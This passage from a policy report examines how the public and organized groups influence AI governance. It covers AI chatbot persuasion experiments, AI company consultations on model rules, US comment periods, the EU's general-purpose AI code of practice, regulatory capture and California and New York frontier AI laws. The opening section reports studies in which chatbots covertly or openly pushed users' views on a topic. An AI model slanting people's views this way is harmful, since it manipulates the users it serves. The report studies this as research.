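The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to encourage economic discussions, 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never encountered the topic, and those who did usually got a short aside. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The comparison with the open conversation probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, since the researchers measured that conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert messages were days or weeks old.

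An AI-led consultation has more in common with the open conversation, because participants have agreed to discuss the issue and the software can raise it immediately. In a smaller test that resembles a consultation even more closely, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told to be positive about it with some people and balanced with others. The positive version shifted views by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and some of the shift remained three weeks later. A slanted AI facilitator could plausibly shift participants' views in the same way.

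None of these experiments shows that an AI facilitator with neutral instructions would push people in one direction. The researchers told the models to persuade or to present one side, and each participant talked to a model alone. In a group, other people might notice a slant and object. But an organizer with good intentions could still give the AI slanted instructions without realizing it.

Organizers could limit the length of AI messages, which would remove the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. They could also compare the result with a process people already trust. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence users' views. In a real consultation, organizers could randomly assign some groups to human facilitators and give every group the same materials. If the groups with AI facilitators became much more favorable to AI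 companies, organizers would need to find out why before giving the results to a government.

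## Consultations run by AI companies

AI companies have tried several of these methods on their own products. Between 2022 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta consulted groups of about 1,000 to nearly 81,000 people. The companies chose the questions and kept the right to ignore the answers. The clearest results are that Anthropic added one principle to its model constitution and OpenAI reworded one rule on political content.

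### How Anthropic turned votes into training rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked Americans to propose principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each step and explains that they did this because a small number of developers were setting the values of AI models and the public had little opportunity to influence them.

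A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the group by race because they depended on the company's demographic data. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family and friends, since a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter excluded people whom AI may affect even though they don't follow news about it.

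Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes a consultation that invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. The researchers started with 21 examples to show people what a useful statement looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

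The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no way to do so. Many AI agents can now send emails, so a new exercise would probably have to let people vote on that statement.

Polis had sorted the voters into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other, and the researchers ranked the statements by how much support they had in both. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought their training method was more likely to work on a document of similar length. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which a statement could reach if about 85% of each group agreed with it.

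The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that this process is a kind of majority rule. Even if everyone in the smaller group had supported a statement, it would have needed support from at least 72% of the larger group to pass.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's training method needs this format because a model writes pairs of responses to the same request and an AI system picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes the model more likely to respond like the chosen one.

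### What the public's principles changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's, which drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. Its principles also tended to describe good behavior, while Anthropic's focused more on what to avoid.

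To test whether the differences mattered, Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models were almost equally capable. The model trained on the public's constitution scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language, compared with 72.4% for the other, and 85.6% on grade-school math, compared with 85.2%.

The public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine categories of a social bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The public's model was also more likely to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

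Human raters found the public's model and Anthropic's about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's on harmlessness, equivalent to choosing it in about 53% of comparisons. The public's model also reflected Americans' political opinions a little less well across the whole spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Since the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, chance may explain some of the differences. They also had no direct way to measure how closely a model followed its principles. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a company can train a model on the public's principles without making it noticeably less capable.

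Anthropic used little from the public exercise in a product. For the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, it kept most of the principles it had published in May 2023 and added one from the exercise. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* describes the added principle as an instruction to be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities, and reports that it reduced stereotype bias.

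Anthropic probably would not have added the principle on accessibility without the public consultation. Its earlier list encouraged fair treatment but did not focus on accessibility, and the company says the new principle came from the consultation. But this was one idea out of 95, Anthropic chose which one to use, and hardly anyone would object to it. The public's document also emphasized objectivity more than Anthropic's did, which was one of the biggest differences between the two, but this did not lead to a new principle.

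### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by funding experiments by other groups. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten $100,000 grants for work on a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the winners.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many of the teams found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team working in the Philippines struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition software handled the local languages badly.

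One team had Americans develop guidelines for AI assistants on divisive subjects, including vaccines, and every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But in each session, a few people felt strongly that no reason justified stopping an assistant from answering certain questions.

OpenAI also ran a pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project in June 2023, in which members of the US public helped rank the risks of AI. OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the list would inform "model evaluations and release criteria". Of all these exercises, this came closest to asking the public when a company should release frontier AI, but OpenAI has not publicly linked any release decision to the list. Its later consultation dealt with how models should behave.

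In January 2024, OpenAI promised to form a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models. The team's main published result came 19 months later.

### What OpenAI accepted and refused

OpenAI calls its model constitution the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how OpenAI's models should behave where people might reasonably disagree. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

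Without reading the Model Spec, participants each reviewed five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

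The 80% figure may overstate support for the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. The model might therefore have favored responses that people like even where the written rules were vague. People may also prefer the response that a rule recommends without endorsing the rule itself.

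OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model suggested changes to the rules and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote proposals. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked that it had understood their answers.

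Staff then decided what to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, reproduces one accepted change, which is mostly a clarification. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate people by exploiting their individual or demographic characteristics. The new one allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, under the same condition, and makes clear that this applies to any topic, politician or party.

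OpenAI was less willing to make the larger changes that participants wanted. Many favored letting the models tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because this could enable individual political targeting on a huge scale. A large share also wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OwnYourAI reports that OpenAI already intended to allow this but postponed it until it had done more research and work on safeguards.

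OpenAI's refusal on political targeting seems reasonable. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending millions of tailored messages. The risk is serious, given how persuasive AI can be in conversation. OpenAI also explained its refusals, unlike most of the governments that received citizens' recommendations on AI.

But the study was a poor way to influence OpenAI's most important rules. The company ranks its rules by authority and wrote that it was less likely to adopt changes to those near the top. Users and other developers cannot override these rules, which cover matters such as catastrophic risks and physical harm. The public had a better chance of changing default behavior, which users can often change themselves.

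### Meta's forums

Meta's Community Forums gave participants more opportunity to talk to each other. The company ran the first in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. Nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment on Meta's virtual reality platform, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Meta held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI. Each had more than 1,000 participants from several countries, who discussed data retention, how open chatbots should be with users, and how chatbots should handle cultural differences.

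Landemore says the forums proved that public deliberation can work on a large scale, but describes them as one-off pilots for measuring sentiment and doesn't name any product that changed because of them. Outsiders would have trouble spotting such a change at a company that doesn't publish detailed rules for how its models should behave. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (November 2025) listed Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI among the developers without such rules. Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs, so anyone can compare the versions before and after a consultation.

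### After the experiments

Anthropic has since consulted far more people, but on questions less connected to a decision. In 2025, it used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took a week and covered 159 countries and 70 languages. No citizens' assembly could hear from so many people in their own words. But the interviews included only people who already used Claude, and the questions Landemore describes sound more like market research than a consultation on rules.

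In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. A small internal team wrote it, and Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. It expects to consult more experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Its announcement doesn't mention the 2023 exercise, the interviews or any plan for a public process.

The new constitution covers questions on which the public might well have views. For example, Anthropic tells Claude in it that not undermining human oversight of AI should generally come before its other ethical commitments. Anthropic reasons that people must be able to correct current models because they may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The argument is strong, but this priority is also a choice about who should have power over AI, and no one outside the company had a vote on it.

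Anthropic could not easily repeat the 2023 method with the new document. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, so researchers could fill a similar list with the statements that won the most support. The new one explains the reasons for Claude's values and how to weigh them against each other, because Anthropic thinks models need to understand these reasons to behave well in new situations. Combining one-line statements from Polis would not produce such a document. Huang and colleagues also left their model to resolve conflicts between principles. A future consultation could ask people to settle particular conflicts or choose between complete drafts.

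OpenAI made a more recent but vague commitment to public input in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which says the company is investing in methods like its 2025 study. Under the process it describes, any employee can propose a change to the rules, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final version. The public can send feedback but has no vote, and OpenAI gives no date for another consultation.

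There is reason to doubt that OpenAI's consultations will grow much larger. In February 2025, the company was running pilots with about 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input, but the study it published that August was about the same size. Landemore, who advised the 2023 grant program, complains that the program never came close to the scale OpenAI's reach would support, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026.

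A thousand well-chosen people can represent one country fairly accurately, but not 19 countries at once. A larger sample would help somewhat, but the bigger problem is that OpenAI's staff would have the final say however many people took part.

### Is this participation washing?

Critics worry that company consultations benefit the company more than the people consulted. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) cites Sloane and colleagues, who condemned participation washing and "exploitative and extractive forms of community involvement" in machine learning. On this view, a company gets useful information and a better reputation without giving participants any control over what it builds.

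Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts for *Going public* between September 2022 and January 2023. The interviewees supported public participation but said that it was expensive, that the work was scattered across teams, and that companies had no incentive to be open about it. They also worried about exploiting participants. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect.

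This study was small, most of its participants were already interested in the subject, and its interviews ended before Anthropic and OpenAI began the programs described here. Both companies published data from their exercises, so they have been more open than the interviews would suggest. The conclusion about decision-making power still fits, because neither company gave up any of that power.

Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that participation needs laws and institutions that give people real power over developers. They suggest new regulation, independent audits and different forms of ownership. They also argue that people should be able to refuse a system altogether. None of the company exercises offered this choice. Participants could influence the product by telling Anthropic which rules its chatbot should follow or telling OpenAI which responses they preferred.

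Maas and Moreno Inglés partly answer the philosopher Himmelreich, who thinks the drawbacks of broad participation in AI outweigh its benefits. Himmelreich argues that AI doesn't create new forms of coercion of the kind that would require democratic approval. They reply that people can't realistically opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. This is a good reason for the public to have some control over AI, but it doesn't show that company consultations are the right way to provide it. Elected governments could regulate hospitals' and banks' use of AI without such consultations.

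The companies have a reasonable case for keeping the results advisory. Participants had little time and received little information about risks. A result that can change from one day to the next is a poor basis for a binding rule, and a few thousand people recruited by a company have no obvious right to decide for everyone else. Some rules also depend on what only the developer knows, such as how reliably a model can judge a user's intentions. OpenAI says that more deliberation and expert input are needed before it makes more consequential changes.

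These are good arguments against obeying a quick survey, but they don't justify letting the company pick whichever results it likes. OpenAI could pay for longer deliberation, tell participants about the risks of political targeting and ask them again. It could also say in advance what would count as a good reason for rejecting a proposal, which would move it up a level on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. That would make it harder for the company to accept only the changes it already favored.

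"Participation washing" is too harsh a description of the 2023 Anthropic exercise, which had a real though tiny effect and whose researchers were careful about what they claimed. They wrote that their method did not cover a company's organizational or governance decisions, and that their work could do harm by distracting from the need for public input in those decisions. The charge would be fairer if a company used such an exercise to argue that the public had approved its rules as a whole. OpenAI's headline finding that people "largely agree" with the Model Spec could easily be used that way, even though the participants never read the document.

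### A council to choose model constitutions

Companies have occasionally experimented with giving users more power. Facebook, now Meta, once let users vote on some of its policies, but the votes were binding only if 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in 2012, fewer than 1% did. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) blames low turnout for the experiment's failure and proposes a smaller body that would not depend on high turnout.

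This "People's AI Constitution Council" would have 100 members, chosen at random to represent the United States. They would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. Their main job would be to choose three model constitutions from a pool of candidates. Frontier developers, universities and nonprofits could submit candidates, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that assesses new models, would test how models trained on each candidate behaved.

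The federal government would then buy AI models only from developers that had trained them on one of the three constitutions. The choice would stand for two years, unless new capabilities made a constitution inadequate and CAISI called the Council back to amend it. Developers could ignore the Council if they gave up federal contracts, or they could sell models with different rules to other customers. Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business and thinks many private customers would prefer models that met the federal standard.

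Ordinary people are better suited to choosing between finished documents than to drafting them, especially now that constitutions are long and complicated. The members would also have far more time than participants in any of the company exercises. The result would bind federal buyers, so no developer could adopt only the parts it liked and still win the contract.

The Council's influence would depend heavily on which rules it could choose from, however. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each submitted the rules they already used and the Council chose those three, nothing would change. The route for public submissions guards against this, but organized groups could collect 100,000 signatures much more easily than unorganized ones. Experts from government and industry would prepare the Council's training materials, which gives developers another way to influence the choice, so independent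 critics should help prepare them.

Testing the candidates would be difficult too. The 2023 experiment showed that researchers can train two models that differ only in their constitutions, but doing this with a dozen candidates and a frontier model would cost much more. CAISI would need developers' cooperation and more stability than it has had recently, when it has lacked a permanent leader. It would also have to check that each model followed the constitution its developer had adopted. OpenAI has published test scenarios for measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec, and CAISI could develop something similar for the Council's choices.

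Frazier reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that democratic institutions might help shape AI constitutions but doubts that today's legislatures have the capacity. Frazier shares that doubt about Congress and adds that many Americans would reject whatever it decided. But Congress or the president would have to set up the Council and change the rules for federal contracts. The elected officials the Council is meant to work around would therefore decide whether to create it and could later abolish it.

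## Official comment periods and expert working groups

A US federal agency making a binding rule has less freedom to ignore the people it consults than an AI company does. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires the agency to publish its proposed rule, let anyone comment in writing, and consider the comments before issuing a final version. Staff remove duplicates, sort the comments by topic, and pass the main points to the people drafting the rule. The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation of what changed and why. Courts also require agencies to answer significant comments, and can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

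An agency has no such duty when it only requests information, as it often does before any rule exists. The president doesn't have to invite comments on an executive order either. The June 2026 order on early access to new models and the unpublished testing framework both avoided the comment process in this way.

### Do comments change rules?

Agencies can answer a comment without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, especially ones from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to the agencies wanting a record that would stand up in court.

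*DOCKET* (2026) reports more encouraging results, finding that agencies respond to commenters' claims and even adopt their wording. But the study used a language model to match comments with changes in the rules, and agencies might have made the matched changes anyway.

When a consultation is not part of making a rule, officials may not respond to comments at all. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, more than half of them from academics. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did not seem responsive to the few people who took part.

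### 10,000 comments on the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan attracted far more interest. In February 2025, the White House asked the public what the plan should contain. According to NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, the plan's aims were to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to avoid burdening private companies unnecessarily. As in Snohomish County, officials asked for the public's views with the main goal already set.

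By the March deadline, 10,068 responses had arrived. The White House (2025) published them in April, so outsiders could compare them with the plan. The think tank IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found that about 93% came from individuals. Around 95% of those individuals wrote about AI and copyright, often because of its effects on artists. Most of their comments were very short and negative.

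IFP focused on 721 submissions from organizations, which made 4,784 recommendations. Nearly a quarter of these were about infrastructure, such as power and data centers. Frontier developers tended to ask for infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided the topics of civil rights and evidence of risks.

The companies wanted different things, however. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted federal law to preempt state rules, while Anthropic supported mandatory testing if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, wanted legally enforceable audits for bias.

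The White House released the plan on July 23. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the plan with 755 submissions from organizations. The table combines the findings of this analysis and the other two.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for copyrighted work used in training | Nearly all individuals and many organizations | Nothing |
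| AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google and others | Included |
| More energy and data centers | Many organizations | Included, with weaker environmental rules than commenters had suggested |
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds |
| A national privacy law | Many organizations | Nothing |
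| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organizations, including some that favored faster development | No binding safeguards; more research and testing |
| Action against "woke AI" | A few organizations | A top priority, with its own executive order |

Industry got more of what it wanted than the individuals did, but this doesn't show its comments were the reason. The administration had already backed a moratorium on state AI laws in Congress, and the president had promised in January, before the consultation began, to remove barriers to AI development. The "woke AI" order is clearer evidence that the White House was following its own priorities.

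The copyright comments had no visible effect on the plan, which leaves copyright out without explaining why. The White House may have left it out because changing the law is up to Congress and the courts were already interpreting it. The comments came from people who chose to write in, so they don't show what most Americans thought. President Trump did address copyright in the speech launching the plan, saying that enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation.

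The way officials sort comments can also reduce individuals' influence. Someone looking for new policy ideas would count 9,000 complaints about copyright as one idea. Tran and colleagues left out attachments shorter than two pages when they studied how commenters use evidence. This removed 10,452 comments, four-fifths of them from individuals. That was reasonable for their study, but an agency using the same filter would lose most of what the public had written.

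### Who wrote the EU's code of practice?

In Europe, outsiders could comment on successive drafts of rules for frontier AI, though developers had better access than anyone else. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of tasks, and a code of practice describes those duties in detail. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the Act.

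The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them partly because they had no financial interest in the matter. They started with 427 submissions from a public consultation and received 354 more on their first draft. The experts wrote that this feedback had led to "substantial changes", but that they had not had time to address everything before the second draft.

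Nearly 1,000 participants could join meetings and send written comments. Developers could do both and also had their own workshops with the experts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* justifies the workshops by describing developers as the code's "main addressees".

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and another group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how different the ordinary meetings were. Participants couldn't unmute themselves. They submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but didn't receive one, so she wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when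 officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google had complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. They did, but their numbers were of limited use because they could not speak.

The third draft, in March 2025, was weaker in several places. The second draft had required developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft made this optional, as Google and Microsoft had requested, in identical wording, in papers sent to EU governments. It also no longer required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets from other companies, only to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about those datasets.

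The experts may have agreed with the companies on the merits. *EU's general purpose AI code*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports the experts' reasoning that a developer can't know every use of a general-purpose model, so businesses that build products with it should be responsible if those products violate human rights. The third draft matches the companies' papers closely enough to suggest influence, but only the experts know whether they would have made the change without being asked.

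Rights groups strongly criticized the third draft of the general-purpose AI code of practice, and the final version, published on July 10, 2025, was a compromise. It still leaves violations of fundamental rights off the list of risks that developers must always assess, but it now requires them to look for other serious risks their models could create. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act, said that members had secured important provisions on rights and copyright. He also said that developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

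Pressure from rights groups and members of parliament therefore probably changed the code, though it did not restore everything from the second draft. This is better evidence of outside influence than anything in the Action Plan, but that influence came mostly from organized groups and elected politicians.

Developers had another advantage because the code depended on their signatures. Meta's top lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the developers stayed out. Reporters Without Borders walked out, but the code could go ahead without it.

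*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta is not on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The signatories now have a task force on how to apply the code, chaired by the AI Office, so they remain in regular contact with officials.

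### Is this regulatory capture?

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, lobbying for a good rule isn't capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence.

Researchers conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of them, experts said that industry sets the agenda, for example by steering discussion toward some problems and away from others. Experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and companies' management of the information that reaches policymakers in 9. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all, whereas in the classic theory of regulatory capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep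 competitors out.

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The study shows which methods of influence well-informed people had noticed, but not how much each one changed policy. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and employees of those companies might have described the same contacts as ordinary consultation.

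Staff and money help companies use all these methods. Five large technology companies spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. Civil society groups often had only one or two people following the entire code of practice process. A company with a large policy team can read every draft, attend every meeting and propose new wording before the deadline, while a small group has to choose which of these to do.

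More recent evidence on whether companies have an information advantage is mixed. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related US government proposals and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. This is evidence against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with research. But a company describing its own unreleased model has nothing to cite, so counting citations misses some of the information that gives developers an advantage.

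Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much broader view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common were attempts to influence how people think and talk about AI, and attempts to get around the law through violations or contentious interpretations. The count shows that such tactics are common, but it doesn't measure how often they changed a decision.

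### What regulators need from developers

Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable, because regulators need technical expertise and information about what companies are doing. A developer may be the only one who knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found or how long a proposed safety test would take. A regulator that refused to talk to developers would probably write rules that were easy to evade or impossible to follow. Companies also have good reasons to discuss security weaknesses in private.

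Developers' technical knowledge doesn't entitle them to a bigger say in every decision. Google and Microsoft could tell the EU how difficult it is to test a model for discrimination, but rights groups had just as much to contribute on whether it was fair to hold these companies or their customers responsible for discrimination. Officials could ask developers technical questions in closed meetings, publish a summary of the answers, and include all the groups when discussing who should be responsible.

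### Money, reasons and the right to object

One proposed remedy is to pay for participation. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) notes that participation is expensive and time-consuming, and argues that companies seeking more of it will probably have to cover the direct costs. Governments could do the same. Money for a few more staff would have helped considerably in groups that had one person following the EU code, but it would not have got them into the developers' workshops. Wei and colleagues recommend both independent funding and better access to policymaking for civil society, which makes more sense than funding alone.

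Governments could also promise to give reasons even when the law doesn't require it. For example, an expert group in California published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), received more than 60 responses, then summarized them in the final report and explained how it had incorporated them. Even with 10,000 comments, the White House could have answered most of the individuals with a page on copyright. Love's findings suggest that officials would often explain themselves without changing anything, but people would at least know which argument they had to defeat.

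A third remedy is to let people challenge decisions. Cohen and Suzor call this contestability, and argue that it requires people who can organize, power divided among several bodies, and information that doesn't come only from the company. People harmed by a binding US rule can already challenge it in court. But the Action Plan has no legal force, so an artist could hardly sue over its omission of copyright.

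In the EU, one member of parliament complained that the code seems to excuse developers, in some circumstances, from keeping records of energy use that the AI Act requires. The Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the inquiry that followed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* dates the inquiry to February 19, 2026. The ombudswoman asked the Commission to explain its position, but she can't overturn the code. A right to go to court would be stronger, although developers could use it too, and they can afford more lawyers.

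The most ambitious proposal is co-governance, in which the public shares power with officials. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, proposes giving people some decision-making authority and some control over the agenda. In the EU process, this could have meant giving rights groups a vote on whether to keep discrimination on the mandatory list.

Many existing examples of co-governance are local, which makes it easier to identify the people a decision affects. Frontier AI could affect almost everyone, and organized groups would probably get most of the seats on a co-governance body. The thousands of individuals who wrote to the White House about copyright would still need someone to represent them.

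## Elections, legislation and industry money

The artists who wrote to the White House about copyright have representatives in the legislators they vote for. Unlike the assemblies on AI, legislators can make rules that frontier developers must obey. But a popular idea has to pass several tests before it becomes such a rule.

Voters have to care enough about AI regulation to choose candidates partly for that reason, but most Americans rank other problems above AI. Candidates who support regulation have to win, and super PACs can pay for advertising against them. The committee that handles the subject has to take up a bill, and its chair, who comes from the majority party, can let the bill die without a vote. Both chambers have to pass it, often after lobbyists have asked for changes. The governor or president has to sign it, and an agency has to enforce it. The bill's supporters have to win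 at every stage, so a company that loses at one can try again to stop or weaken it at the next.

AI companies and their executives also give money directly to the politicians who control the agenda. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 in contributions to the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and $104,300 to the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Both had safe seats, so the donors probably cared more about access than about who won.

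### What California and New York require

In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, the state's first frontier AI bill. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

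Newsom then turned to the expert group that later took public comments on its draft report. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on the group's work for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing dangerous AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, reduced the fines and brought the law close to California's.

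| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main targets | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Write and follow a safety plan, with yearly outside audits | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety plan |
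| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the compute used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. Its most useful provision requires large developers to keep safety promises that used to be voluntary. But developers write those promises themselves, so they can reduce their obligations by promising less.

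Neither state requires developers to get a license or pass a government test before releasing a model, so neither law would have let state officials stop the release of Fable 5. Legislators in both states voted to ban the release of dangerous models, but the governors rejected the bans.

### How Congress tried to override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. Such bills are supposed to deal with the budget. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, Senator Ted Cruz tied the Senate's version more closely to federal broadband money after the chamber's rules adviser raised concerns. Public Citizen calculated that the ban would have blocked at least 200 state laws, on subjects from deepfakes to self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government, *State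 Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*, 2025).

A compromise to cut the ban to five years collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal once the ban was certain to lose.

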